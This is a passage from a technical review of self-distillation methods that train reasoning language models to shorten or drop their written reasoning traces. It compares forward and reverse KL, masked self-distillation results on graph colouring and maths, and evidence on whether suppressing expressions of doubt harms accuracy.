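### How the teacher scores an attempt

Kalwar and colleagues call their version masked self-distillation because it masks, or hides, part of the teacher's trace from the student. The loss is

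$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,z_{\le k},y_{<t})\Big)\right],\qquad k=\lfloor\alpha m\rfloor.$$

Here $x$ is a question from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is the student's attempt at it, with $L$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the attempt before position $t$. The student's probabilities are $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the set of trained parameters, and the frozen teacher's are $\pi_T$. The teacher's trace $z$ has $m$ tokens, and the teacher is given the first $k$ of them, a fraction $\alpha$ of the trace. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over questions and attempts.

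The student and teacher both continue the text $y_{<t}$ that the student generated. The teacher differs only in having thinking switched on and $z_{\le k}$ in its context. At $\alpha = 0$ its context contains nothing extra, and $\alpha = 1$ is the fully masked version.

Suppose the student writes "The boxes hold 17 × 24 = 398 pencils." The teacher has read a trace containing 408, so it gives 398 a very low probability. The divergence is large at that position, and training shifts the student towards 408.

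Scores after the mistake are less useful. Thinking Machines show a graded attempt whose wrong final answer gets no penalty because it follows predictably from the earlier text. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) calls this problem prefix failure. Once an attempt contains an error that a correct solution would have to take back, the teacher's probabilities can be an unreliable guide to what should come next.

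### Why the loss favours the teacher's likeliest outputs

The divergence in this loss puts the student's probabilities first, an order known as reverse KL. Forward KL puts the teacher's first. To see how they differ, let $q(v)$ and $p(v)$ be the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $v$, and let $s_v$ be the raw score that the student's network gives that token before converting scores into probabilities. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives how each divergence changes with that score:

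$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{forward}}}{\partial s_v}=q(v)-p(v),\qquad \frac{\partial D_{\text{reverse}}}{\partial s_v}=q(v)\left[\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}-D_{\text{reverse}}\right].$$

Suppose the teacher gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, while the student gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The derivative of forward KL with respect to B's score is −0.399, and that of reverse KL is about −0.0065. Training moves the score in the opposite direction to the derivative, so both raise the student's probability of B, but reverse KL pushes about 60 times more weakly. *OPSRD* (2026) points out that reverse KL's push disappears as the student's probability approaches zero, and prefers forward KL for teaching a student things it rarely writes.

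Reverse KL heavily penalises the student for producing tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. The student therefore stops producing them and concentrates on likely tokens it can already produce, a behaviour researchers call mode-seeking. Training on the student's own text adds to the effect, because approaches the student never produces receive no score.

In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learning facts it did not know scored 38.0% with forward KL and 11.0% with reverse KL. The gap was smaller on a tool-use task that the model could already do about a third of the time, where it scored 66.3% with forward KL and 55.7% with reverse KL. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best divergence depends on the task, and that mode-seeking divergences often improve quality but reduce variety.

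For training a model to skip its reasoning, reverse KL looks well suited to teaching a shorter style that the model can already write, but poorly suited to teaching a calculation that it can't yet do without writing out the steps.

### The masked self-distillation experiments

Kalwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on either 7,500 GSM8K problems or 10,000 graph-colouring problems, leaving out any the teacher got wrong. The students had a percentage $\alpha$ of the trace hidden, set to 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100%. Attempts could be up to 8,192 tokens long in training and about 32,000 in testing.

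The students started in no-think mode, which Qwen3 enters when the prompt already contains an empty thinking block. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) notes that the smaller Qwen3 models learned both the thinking and no-think modes from larger models, through supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation. The no-think model had therefore already been through this kind of training before the experiment, which makes it a fairly demanding baseline.

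For comparison, Kalwar and colleagues fine-tuned another set of students on fixed text. If 70% of the trace was hidden, the target was the remaining 30% followed by the solution. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B after training on graph colouring, with the average number of output tokens in brackets. The harder graphs need six colours, and the hub graphs also have a few points with many connections.

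| Model | Familiar graphs | Harder graphs | Hub graphs | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, thinking off | 29.2% (1,576) | 13.7% (1,254) | 18.4% (1,566) | 86.1% (258) |
| Untouched, thinking on (teacher) | 91.9% (6,185) | 45.4% (15,489) | 62.1% (12,134) | 94.2% (2,332) |
| SFT, 100% hidden | 88.7% (68) | 11.4% (68) | 26.2% (68) | 0.0% (32,000) |
| On-policy, 100% hidden | 11.5% (67) | 10.5% (66) | 10.6% (115) | 87.0% (299) |
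| SFT, 70% hidden | 94.2% (2,631) | 52.7% (5,899) | 72.1% (4,681) | 68.5% (4,866) |
| On-policy, 70% hidden | 97.5% (3,274) | 79.5% (6,906) | 88.3% (5,185) | 87.7% (549) |
| SFT, nothing hidden | 95.4% (5,433) | 55.9% (13,369) | 70.1% (10,248) | 84.8% (4,606) |
| On-policy, nothing hidden | 92.3% (6,369) | 46.7% (12,439) | 65.7% (10,186) | 92.6% (1,670) |

### Two ways to fail with a bare answer

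When the whole reasoning trace was hidden, supervised fine-tuning produced a model that answered well without reasoning on familiar graphs but was mostly wrong elsewhere. On GSM8K, it kept writing until it hit the token limit and got nothing right, although the original model solved 86% of the same problems with thinking off.

The on-policy student avoided the collapse, but it never learned to colour graphs. On all three kinds of graph, its answers without working were worse than the original no-think model's answers with working. It scored 87.0% on GSM8K, but the original model had already scored 86.1%, so this reflects a skill it already had. Using a larger model didn't help much. The fully masked Qwen3-8B student scored 22.1% on familiar graphs, down from 33.2% before training.

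The loss may explain this. A teacher that has read the whole trace goes straight to the list of colours, so it gives a low probability to almost any working the student writes. The student can already write a bare list, so it learns to do that quickly. Choosing the right colours is much harder to learn, because the teacher's choices come from a trace that the student never sees. The teacher may also penalise correct answers. Swapping colours 1 and 2 throughout a valid colouring gives another valid one, but if the trace ended with the first, the teacher will probably give the second a low probability.

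Kalwar and colleagues report that training had converged, so running it longer may not have helped. Having too few layers can't fully explain the failure, since the fine-tuned student could answer without writing out its reasoning on familiar graphs.

### Why fine-tuning did more damage elsewhere

The GSM8K collapse fits other evidence on forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that a model forgets more when training moves its output probabilities further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. On-policy methods reached the same accuracy on the new task while moving these probabilities less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage to training on the model's own text, and reports that supervised fine-tuning causes much less forgetting if the model regenerates its training text in each pass through the data.

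Kalwar and colleagues' comparison can't separate this effect from the effect of the amount of training. Fine-tuning ran for far more steps and used ten times the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters. A fine-tuned model could therefore have moved much further from the original even if the source of the text made no difference.

The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, though, because all the fine-tuned students trained for the same number of steps. Their GSM8K accuracy fell as more of the trace was hidden, from 84.8% with nothing hidden to 82.2%, 77.0%, 68.5% and then zero. Learning to leave out reasoning on graphs seems to have damaged their reasoning on maths too. The five on-policy students all scored between 87.0% and 92.6% on GSM8K.

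The two methods also use different divergences. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) points out that researchers usually combine the teacher's text with forward KL and the student's text with reverse KL, although either text can be used with either divergence. Training on the student's text with forward KL for a comparable number of steps would show whether the on-policy colouring student failed because of the text or the divergence.

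### Good generalization with part of the trace

On graph colouring, Kalwar and colleagues' conclusion that their students generalize robustly holds only for students that still write a reasoning trace. With 70% of the trace hidden, the 4B student beat its teacher by 34 points on the harder graphs and 26 on the hub graphs, using about half as many tokens. The 8B student did best with 50% hidden, scoring 85.6% and 93.3% against its teacher's 64.4% and 81.5%. These results are impressive for shortened traces, but they are not evidence that a direct-answer model would generalize.

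Kalwar and colleagues attribute the gains over the teacher to on-policy training. But the student with nothing hidden also trained on its own attempts, and it scored below even the student fine-tuned on complete traces, by 9 points on the harder graphs and 4 on the hub graphs.

Hiding some of the trace probably helps partly because the teacher often reasons for too long. Its attempts at the harder graphs averaged 15,489 tokens, so a fair number probably hit the limit of about 32,000. On the hub graphs, its response lengths fell into two clusters, one short and one long, while the partly masked students mostly had a single cluster of short responses. A student that answers sooner can score higher than a teacher that hits the limit, even if the student is no better at each step.

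The partly masked students also seem to have gone back to thinking. Their prompt contains an empty thinking block, yet they write a long trace and close it with the end-of-thinking marker. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) describes Qwen3-4B switching from no-think to thinking mode in the same way during another form of self-distillation. Much of the jump from 29% on familiar graphs to over 95% may therefore come from reactivating an existing ability. This doesn't explain the large gains over the teacher on harder graphs, which may have another cause, such as the shorter traces.

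One printed example hints at what the students did learn. In it, an 8B student with 70% of the trace hidden starts by listing colours for eight of the ten points, before any visible working. Seven of the eight match its final answer, which is correct. The eighth clashes with a neighbouring point, and the student changes it later in the trace. The student seems able to produce a rough colouring internally but to need the written trace to find and fix the errors. That would also explain why most bare answers were wrong, although one example can't establish it.

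### Grade-school and competition maths

Hiding the whole trace worked much better on GSM8K, where the 4B student scored 91.4% with about an eighth of its teacher's tokens. But nearly all of the token saving comes from switching thinking off. Compared with the original model with thinking off, training added 5 points of accuracy and 44 tokens. The student still writes short worked solutions, so comparing it with the teacher overstates how much reasoning the training internalized.

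The extra tokens alone don't explain the higher accuracy, because the fully masked colouring student also wrote about 300 tokens per GSM8K question and scored only 87.0%. Training on maths therefore did improve the worked solutions. Qwen3-8B gained even more, going from 80.7% to 92.8%, close to its teacher's 94.6%. But with thinking off, the untouched 8B model oddly scored below the untouched 4B one, so part of the 8B model's gain may come from fixing a simple problem such as the answer format.

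None of the improvement carried over to AIME 2025. Students that wrote a shortened trace did far better there than the fully masked one, but their accuracy fell as more of the trace was hidden:

| Share of trace hidden | AIME 2025 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, untouched with thinking on | 61.1% | 18,190 |
| 30% | 54.4% | 14,673 |
| 50% | 51.1% | 13,730 |
| 70% | 44.4% | 13,146 |
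| 100% | 17.8% | 1,609 |

Kalwar and colleagues describe the 30% student as close to the teacher. The difference is two problems out of 30, and scores varied by about that much between runs, so it is unclear whether the student is worse. The 70% student's loss of 17 points, or five problems, is stronger evidence of a real decline. The partly masked students still wrote more on harder questions. With 70% hidden, the student wrote about 1,100 tokens per GSM8K problem and 13,100 per AIME problem.

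### A change of subject, and a smaller student

The maths-trained students could still colour graphs if they kept part of the trace. For Qwen3-8B, the student with 30% of the trace hidden scored 87% on the familiar type of graph and the one with 50% hidden scored 85.5%, while the teacher scored 95.5%. The student with 30% hidden made nearly three times as many errors as the teacher, though Kalwar and colleagues describe these results as slightly lower performance. That student's responses were about a fifth shorter than the teacher's. The maths-trained 4B students also lost some accuracy, and they wrote longer responses than the teacher.

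Both 8B students did much better than the untouched model with thinking off, which scored 33%. Training on grade-school maths more likely brought back their thinking mode, which already worked on graphs, than taught them graph colouring. The same probably happened to the student trained on colouring with nothing hidden, since it scored 92.6% on GSM8K and wrote more than six times as much as the untouched model with thinking off.

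Kalwar and colleagues describe their results on Countdown, a number puzzle, as similar. They trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles with three or four numbers, and the partly masked students matched the teacher's accuracy on every test. But the students wrote only a few hundred fewer tokens than the teacher on familiar puzzles and on those with smaller targets, and they wrote more than the teacher on puzzles with five numbers. A student can therefore lose its efficiency outside the training data even if it stays accurate.

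The method also works when the teacher and student are different models. Kalwar and colleagues used Qwen3-8B in thinking mode to teach graph colouring to Qwen3-1.7B. The partly masked students scored 30 to 40 points higher than the small model's own thinking mode, on familiar graphs and on both unfamiliar kinds, and used far fewer tokens. These students also wrote shortened traces, so the experiment adds to the evidence for partial masking but is not evidence for or against bare answers.

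### Hiding the whole trace on harder training problems

The fully masked students may have failed on AIME more because their training problems were easy than because the trace was missing. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar set-up on competition-style maths in *Learning from Think-Mode Advantage via On-Policy Distillation*. Their teacher reads a complete trace and scores the attempts of a student in no-think mode, but the loss uses forward KL. The student's answers have no length limit beyond the usual budget, so they are worked solutions and may contain a good deal of reasoning.

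| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 (maths) | LiveCodeBench v5 (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, thinking off | 13.5% | 10.0% | 40.6% | 11.2% |
| Student, thinking off | 29.2% | 25.0% | 57.6% | 13.3% |
| Untouched, thinking on | 43.3% | 36.0% | 73.7% | 31.1% |

Training closed about half of the gap between the two modes in maths and about a tenth of it in code. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B gained almost nothing in maths, and its AIME24 score fell from 2.5% to 2.2%. Each test used problems roughly like those the student had trained on, so the gains are evidence that worked solutions can improve on hard problems, but not that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar kinds of problems.

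Ren and colleagues also identify a weakness in giving the teacher one fixed trace. Two students might reach the same correct answer, one with a formula and the other by working up from smaller cases. If the teacher's trace used the formula, its probabilities will conflict with the second solution throughout. They address this by giving more weight to attempts where the teacher got a better result than the student and where the trace fits the student's approach. This raised the 1.7B student's AIME24 score to 35.2%. When they instead favoured attempts that fitted the trace poorly, average maths accuracy was lower than with equal weighting.

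Self-distillation can also leave maths scores flat or lower them. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a Qwen3-1.7B student's score with thinking off fell from 12.4% to 12.0%. The teacher also had thinking off, so the student had no stronger mode to learn from, whereas Ren and colleagues' student started far behind its teacher, as did Kalwar and colleagues' on GSM8K.

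## Whether doubt and self-correction survive

Some of the text in a reasoning trace doesn't advance the calculation. A model may write "Wait, is that right?", consider a second method, or redo a sum. This can help it notice an error, as when the model changed 398 to 408 in the pencil trace. It can also help the model test a finished answer, or keep an alternative open until there is a reason to drop it. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, call the written expression of uncertainty epistemic verbalization. They argue that self-distillation suppresses it, and that models then do worse on unfamiliar problems.

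They illustrate this with a problem from AIME24. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99.

The top row is a, b, c and the bottom row is d, e, f. The first condition forces each column's two digits to add up to 9, because two digits can't add up to 19 and so nothing carries. The six digits therefore total 27. The second condition says that 10(a + b + c) + (d + e + f) = 99. Subtracting the total leaves 9(a + b + c) = 72, so the top row adds up to 8. Three digits can do that in 45 ways, and each choice fixes the bottom row, so the answer is 45.

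A model trained by self-distillation worked out both facts, including that the top row adds up to 8. It then counted ten possible pairs for each column and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, ignoring the limit on the top row. It checked that the sample grid in the question fitted its solution, but this couldn't show whether the count also included invalid grids. Checking another of its 1,000 grids could have exposed the mistake. For example, with zeros on top and nines below, the rows add up to 999, but the columns add up to only 27.

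A model trained by GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, used both facts and answered 45. It also rechecked whether the columns could add up to anything but 9, tried two more grids, and considered whether leading zeros were allowed, but none of these checks changed its answer. The example shows what a good check could catch, but it is weak evidence that checking made the difference, because the GRPO model had simply derived the answer correctly.

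### What a worked solution does to doubt

Kim and colleagues first measured how much doubt a model expresses when its prompt contains help. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, on 100 competition-style problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. They counted occurrences of ten marker words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". The last column of the table shows these counts divided by response length.

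| What the prompt contained besides the question | Correct | Average tokens | Doubt words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct solution without its trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response the model wrote after reading the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A correct solution with its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

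The number of doubt words fell by a factor of 21 when the prompt included the full solution. Most of the drop came from responses being seven times shorter, but doubt words also became about three times less frequent in the remaining text. Including the solution without its trace had surprisingly little effect, even though it contained the final answer.

Kim and colleagues measure the help by how much it reduces uncertainty about a correct response, a quantity called conditional mutual information. If $q$ is the question, $k$ the added context, $r$ an ideal correct response and $H$ a measure of uncertainty, it is

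$$I(r; k \mid q) = H(r \mid q) - H(r \mid q, k).$$ Information theory guarantees that the full solution is at least as informative as either text derived from it. It doesn't determine which of the two derived texts is more informative, although Kim and colleagues rank them, so their claim that doubt falls steadily as information rises is partly an assumption.

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. One version learned from responses written without help, which averaged about 12,000 tokens, and the other from responses written with the full solution in the prompt, which averaged about 2,000.

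| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned on unguided responses | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuned on solution-guided responses | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Keeping only correct answers, a common safeguard in distillation, didn't prevent the damage. But the guided responses may have lacked reasoning steps as well as doubt, because the model had the solution in its prompt and could skip steps it would otherwise have needed to work out. A student that imitates those responses learns to skip the same steps without having the solution, so the experiment doesn't show whether the missing doubt or the missing steps caused the damage.

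### Doubt in on-policy training

The same problem appears when the student generates its own attempts. Kim and colleagues used SDPO, a form of on-policy self-distillation in which a frozen teacher is given a correct solution. They trained on about 14,000 varied maths problems and compared the results with GRPO.

GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's AIME24 score from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO with full solutions lowered the score by about 41%. That figure appears to be relative, which would put the score near 32%. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B lost 12% of its score and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost 46%. Removing the trace from the teacher's solution made the DeepSeek model's drop smaller, but the model still scored below its starting point.

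The training signal is especially strong on expressions of doubt. The average KL divergence between the student and the teacher was 0.076 across frequent tokens, but it was up to 6.8 times as large at "Hmm" and two to four times as large at forms of "wait". A teacher that has already read the answer assigns hesitation a low probability, so training pushes the student to stop hesitating.

Kim and colleagues tried several remedies. Asking the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible raised its use of doubt words from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, but the student still lost a lot of accuracy. Cutting SDPO's learning rate tenfold, to match GRPO's, only delayed the decline. Updating the teacher along with the student made the results worse, because each increase in the student's confidence made the teacher more confident in the next round.

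Of these models, Qwen3-8B with thinking off is the closest to a direct-answer model, although it still writes worked solutions. SDPO roughly halved its response length on AMC23 and raised its accuracy from 67% to 73%. On the harder AIME24, accuracy fell from 25% to 23%. GRPO produced far larger gains on both tests by training the model to write longer responses that express more doubt. Kim and colleagues report an AMC23 gain of around 36 points, which is impossible from a starting score of 67%, so they may mean a relative gain of 36%.

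They also varied the number of training problems for this model from 1 to 512. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores while making responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, further shortening began to keep its training score below GRPO's. On unfamiliar problems, SDPO reduced performance most when trained on the fewest problems, and the model still scored below the original even after training on the full set. GRPO kept improving as the number of problems grew.

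This may explain why earlier researchers found that SDPO improved chemistry scores while making answers shorter and less hesitant. Their chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six types, and they tested on a held-out tenth of it. Their programming benchmark used the same 131 problems for training and testing. Kim and colleagues argue that doubt is mostly redundant on repetitive questions and becomes useful as questions get more varied. The experiment on training-set size supports this argument because it keeps the subject fixed. It also suggests that the chemistry models could have lost accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of chemistry without the test detecting the loss.

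### Does losing doubt cause the errors?

In all these experiments, trace length changed along with doubt. To test doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues penalised their ten marker words during GRPO training. GRPO gives each token a weight $A_t$, called its advantage, which is positive when an attempt did better than others on the same question. For every doubt word, they replaced it with

$$\tilde A_t = \min(A_t,\,-0.5),$$

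so training discouraged the word even in a correct attempt. The model wrote shorter responses and scored lower, but the harm was smaller than under SDPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could still express doubt in other words. Another possibility is that SDPO also removes useful steps, as solution-guided fine-tuning probably does. The penalty also discouraged ordinary uses of words such as "check" and "likely". Penalising equally common words that have nothing to do with doubt would have been a useful control.

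Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in the group's companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. They told each model to solve problems without expressing doubt, kept 800 traces with correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on them. The models had no solution to read, so they couldn't skip steps by relying on one.

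| Model | AIME24 before | AIME24 after | Problems lost, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 11 |

The losses of the first three models could largely be noise, but those of the two reasoning models are much harder to dismiss. Fine-tuning alone probably didn't cause them, since training on 800 unguided traces had barely affected the 7B model. The instruction not to express doubt may have shortened the traces or changed them in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, these losses are fairly good evidence that training away doubt can make a reasoning model less accurate.

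### How often doubt finds an error

In the companion paper, Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways a model corrects itself. A reactive correction follows a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check, while a proactive correction starts from doubt when no problem is visible. Correcting the grid answer of 1,000 required a proactive correction, because the working before it contained no contradiction.

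Researchers used GPT-5 to find responses that took a wrong path, corrected it and reached the right answer. In models without reasoning training, fewer than 1% of responses did this, and nearly all of the corrections were reactive. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode produced 755 such responses, 179 of them through proactive correction. Across four reasoning models, 22 to 35% of the corrections were proactive.

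Most proactive doubt is misplaced, however. On average, only 24.4% of these corrections came when the model had gone wrong, and for Qwen3-14B the figure was 15.8%. Kim and colleagues argue that such doubt is still worth having, because without it a model has no reason to revisit an error that causes no visible contradiction.

In one experiment, researchers cut off failed attempts by two base models (models without reasoning training) at points between 20% and 90% of the way through. They then inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the attempts recovered. Some also recovered when the model continued without the phrase, though almost none did after a cut at 90%. The inserted doubt therefore helped, particularly late in an attempt. But the experiment included only failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many correct attempts the same phrase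 would ruin, and its net value depends on that.

The companion paper also has a proof that occasional doubt is enough to settle on an answer. If each token has a probability of at least $\rho$ of expressing doubt, and each expression of doubt reduces uncertainty by at least $\delta$, the expected number of tokens before uncertainty falls from $H_0$ to $\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[H_0]-\eta}{\rho\,\delta}.$$

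If uncertainty starts at 3 bits, the target is 0.5 bits, and doubt appears in 1% of tokens and removes 0.1 bits each time, the bound is 2,500 tokens. The proof assumes that doubt always reduces uncertainty by a minimum amount, which is most of what it needs to prove. Lower uncertainty also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can become certain of a wrong one.

### The case that reflection matters little

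Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found that models gain little from going back over their work. They examined 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks. They used a language model to find each possible final answer in a trace, and counted everything after the first one as reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 17 to 48% of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

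This measure leaves out a lot of checking. In the pencil trace, the change from 398 to 408 comes before the first possible answer, 350, so Kang and colleagues would count it as part of the first try. Only the final check, 350 + 58 = 408, would count as reflection. Their results are good evidence that models recheck finished answers too often, but don't measure the value of doubt during the first attempt.

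Losing a few percentage points of accuracy can also matter a lot when a model is already accurate. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found its first possible answer, which saved 30% of the tokens. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4% on MATH500, so the error rate more than doubled. On AIME25, it fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. Part of the loss may come from the detector's mistakes.

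Kang and colleagues' training experiment is more relevant to distillation. They fine-tuned two ordinary models on traces that stopped at the first candidate answer and on traces that continued to the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. The longer traces gave an average gain of 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers. Adding more examples of successful corrections didn't make the students better at correcting themselves. Deleting seemingly useless reflection from training data could therefore lower a student's accuracy even if the student never uses reflection to fix an answer. Kang and colleagues suggest the longer traces help by showing the student several approaches to the same problem.

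Banning doubt words while a model is running often does little harm. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) made it almost impossible for a model to write words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", and more general ones such as "but" and "however". They compared this with a prompt meant to make the model skip its thinking. The table gives their AIME25 results, averaged over five runs, with average token counts in brackets.

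| Model | Normal | Doubt words banned | Prompted to skip thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% (15,240) | 68.0% (10,548) | 40.0% (8,167) |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 59.3% (16,257) | 62.7% (12,490) | 31.3% (5,549) |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% (14,987) | 64.4% (12,930) | 20.0% (2,165) |

These models didn't need the words, but their scores fell by 27 to 47 points when they lost most of their reasoning. They also kept checking their work when the words were banned. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the model noticed that one solution of an equation was invalid and discarded it.

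*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports a similar result. Penalising such words while the model was running shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens with little loss of accuracy. The share of failures due to excessive reflection or to running out of tokens fell from 86% to 37%, so doubt can also keep a model from reaching the answer.

In the companion paper's less successful test of the same idea, Kim and colleagues suppressed doubt words in two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. Scores fell by around 10%, although the models sometimes expressed doubt in other ways. Those models learned to reason by imitating another model's traces, while the ones in the table had reinforcement learning, which may explain some of the difference. Fine-tuning on confident traces changes how a model reasons, whereas banning words leaves its parameters unchanged, so it is reasonable to expect fine-tuning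 to do more damage.

### Valid traces and useful traces

A more radical objection comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which also developed masked self-distillation. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that models often reach correct solutions through invalid reasoning traces, and that models trained on deliberately corrupted traces can outperform models trained on correct ones. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes maze experiments in which a program can check every step of a trace. The validity of the trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the solution, especially on problems outside the training distribution. The paper concludes that a trace may help because it follows a consistent pattern, regardless of what its steps mean.

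*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found a closer relationship between correct answers and valid traces on grade-school maths, where nearly every correct answer to a familiar problem came with a valid trace. On unfamiliar problems, a correct answer was weaker evidence of a valid trace, but training on clean traces still substantially improved accuracy. The paper therefore treats a trace's validity and its usefulness as separate properties.

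That distinction removes much of the apparent conflict with Kim and colleagues. About three-quarters of the proactive doubts they found were misplaced, but doubt can be useful even if it is usually wrong. The Arizona State experiments are good evidence that a trace is not a reliable account of how the model got its answer, but weak evidence that the model could do without the trace.

### Why masked self-distillation looked safer

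Kalwar and colleagues report much better generalization than Kim and colleagues, although both teams use on-policy self-distillation. Their losses differ slightly, since Kalwar and colleagues use reverse KL and Kim and colleagues' runs use the related but symmetrical Jensen–Shannon divergence. Differences in the experiments seem more important.

Kalwar and colleagues' student models start with thinking off, so they have little written doubt to lose. Most of Kim and colleagues' large losses came from models that started with thinking on. The two studies' results are close when both start with thinking off. Kim and colleagues' Qwen3-8B lost two points on AIME24, and Kalwar and colleagues' fully masked Qwen3-4B lost one point on AIME 2025. However, the fully masked student's AIME score was 71% lower than that of the original model with thinking on, a bigger gap than the 46% loss in the worst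 of Kim and colleagues' on-policy runs.

The studies also use different training and test problems. Grade-school maths and one family of graphs are narrow training sets, and if Kim and colleagues are right, doubt should matter least on such sets. GSM8K and MATH500 are much easier than AIME, where the masked students that kept part of their trace also lost accuracy.

Those students did very well on the harder graphs, and the task may be part of the reason. A wrong colouring gives two connected points the same colour, so a model can find its errors by reactive checking, whereas an overcount in a competition problem may produce no contradiction. The teacher had also read only part of a trace and still had reasoning left to do, so it had less reason to discourage doubt. Counting doubts and successful corrections in the students' traces would test both explanations.

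Kim and colleagues also tried a set-up closer to masked self-distillation, with thinking off for the student and on for the teacher. It follows a method called OPSD, which trains only on the first 1,024 tokens of each response. Qwen3-1.7B improved at first and wrote longer responses, but its performance then declined steadily. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the decline came from a change in reasoning or a mismatch between the two prompt formats. Either way, the result at one stopping point may not hold after further training, so it would help to have AIME scores for Kalwar and colleagues' students from throughout their 200 updates.

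### Checking inside the network

A model that stops writing its doubts might still check its work internally. Its internal states contain no information beyond the text that produced them, but they contain the results of computation, which the model can use through attention when it produces later tokens. Lin and colleagues' arithmetic model passed unwritten results from one equation to the next in this way, and a network could, in principle, do the same with a sign that something is wrong. The companion paper therefore goes too far when it argues that unwritten uncertainty can't affect what follows because each new token depends only on the text so far.

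Kim and colleagues offer indirect evidence on whether such a sign survives training. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In the DeepSeek model's unguided responses, entropy averaged 0.385 overall and 1.34 at doubt words, so the model tends to write "wait" or "maybe" where it is unsure how to continue. SDPO lowered its average entropy from 0.378 to 0.248, while GRPO raised it to 0.401. Kim and colleagues interpret the drop under SDPO as a real reduction in internal uncertainty. If they are right, SDPO removes the doubt itself along with the words, leaving the network little to act on.

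Entropy is a poor guide to whether a model can detect its own errors, though. It measures uncertainty about the next token, and a model that has learned never to write "Hmm" will have lower entropy wherever that word used to be likely. In Qwen3-8B with thinking off, SDPO hardly changed entropy (from 0.100 to 0.099), even though it shortened the responses. A better test is to train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer will be right, then apply it to unfamiliar questions. Researchers could also alter the states that the classifier relies on and see whether the answer changes, because the classifier might be picking up something the model never uses, such as the difficulty of the question.

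A model that reliably detected an error might still be unable to repair it. The companion paper cites Gladys Tyen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models can't find reasoning errors but can correct them when told where they are. It also cites evidence that models miss errors in their own output that they would fix in text given to them. A model that answers without writing out its reasoning has to detect the error, locate it and redo the calculation in its remaining layers. The student in Kalwar and colleagues' graph-colouring example seems to have produced a nearly correct colouring internally, but it fixed the remaining clash in writing. Detecting an error it can't repair could still lower a direct-answer model's confidence, which would be useful to anyone relying on the answer.

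### When traces disappear by accident

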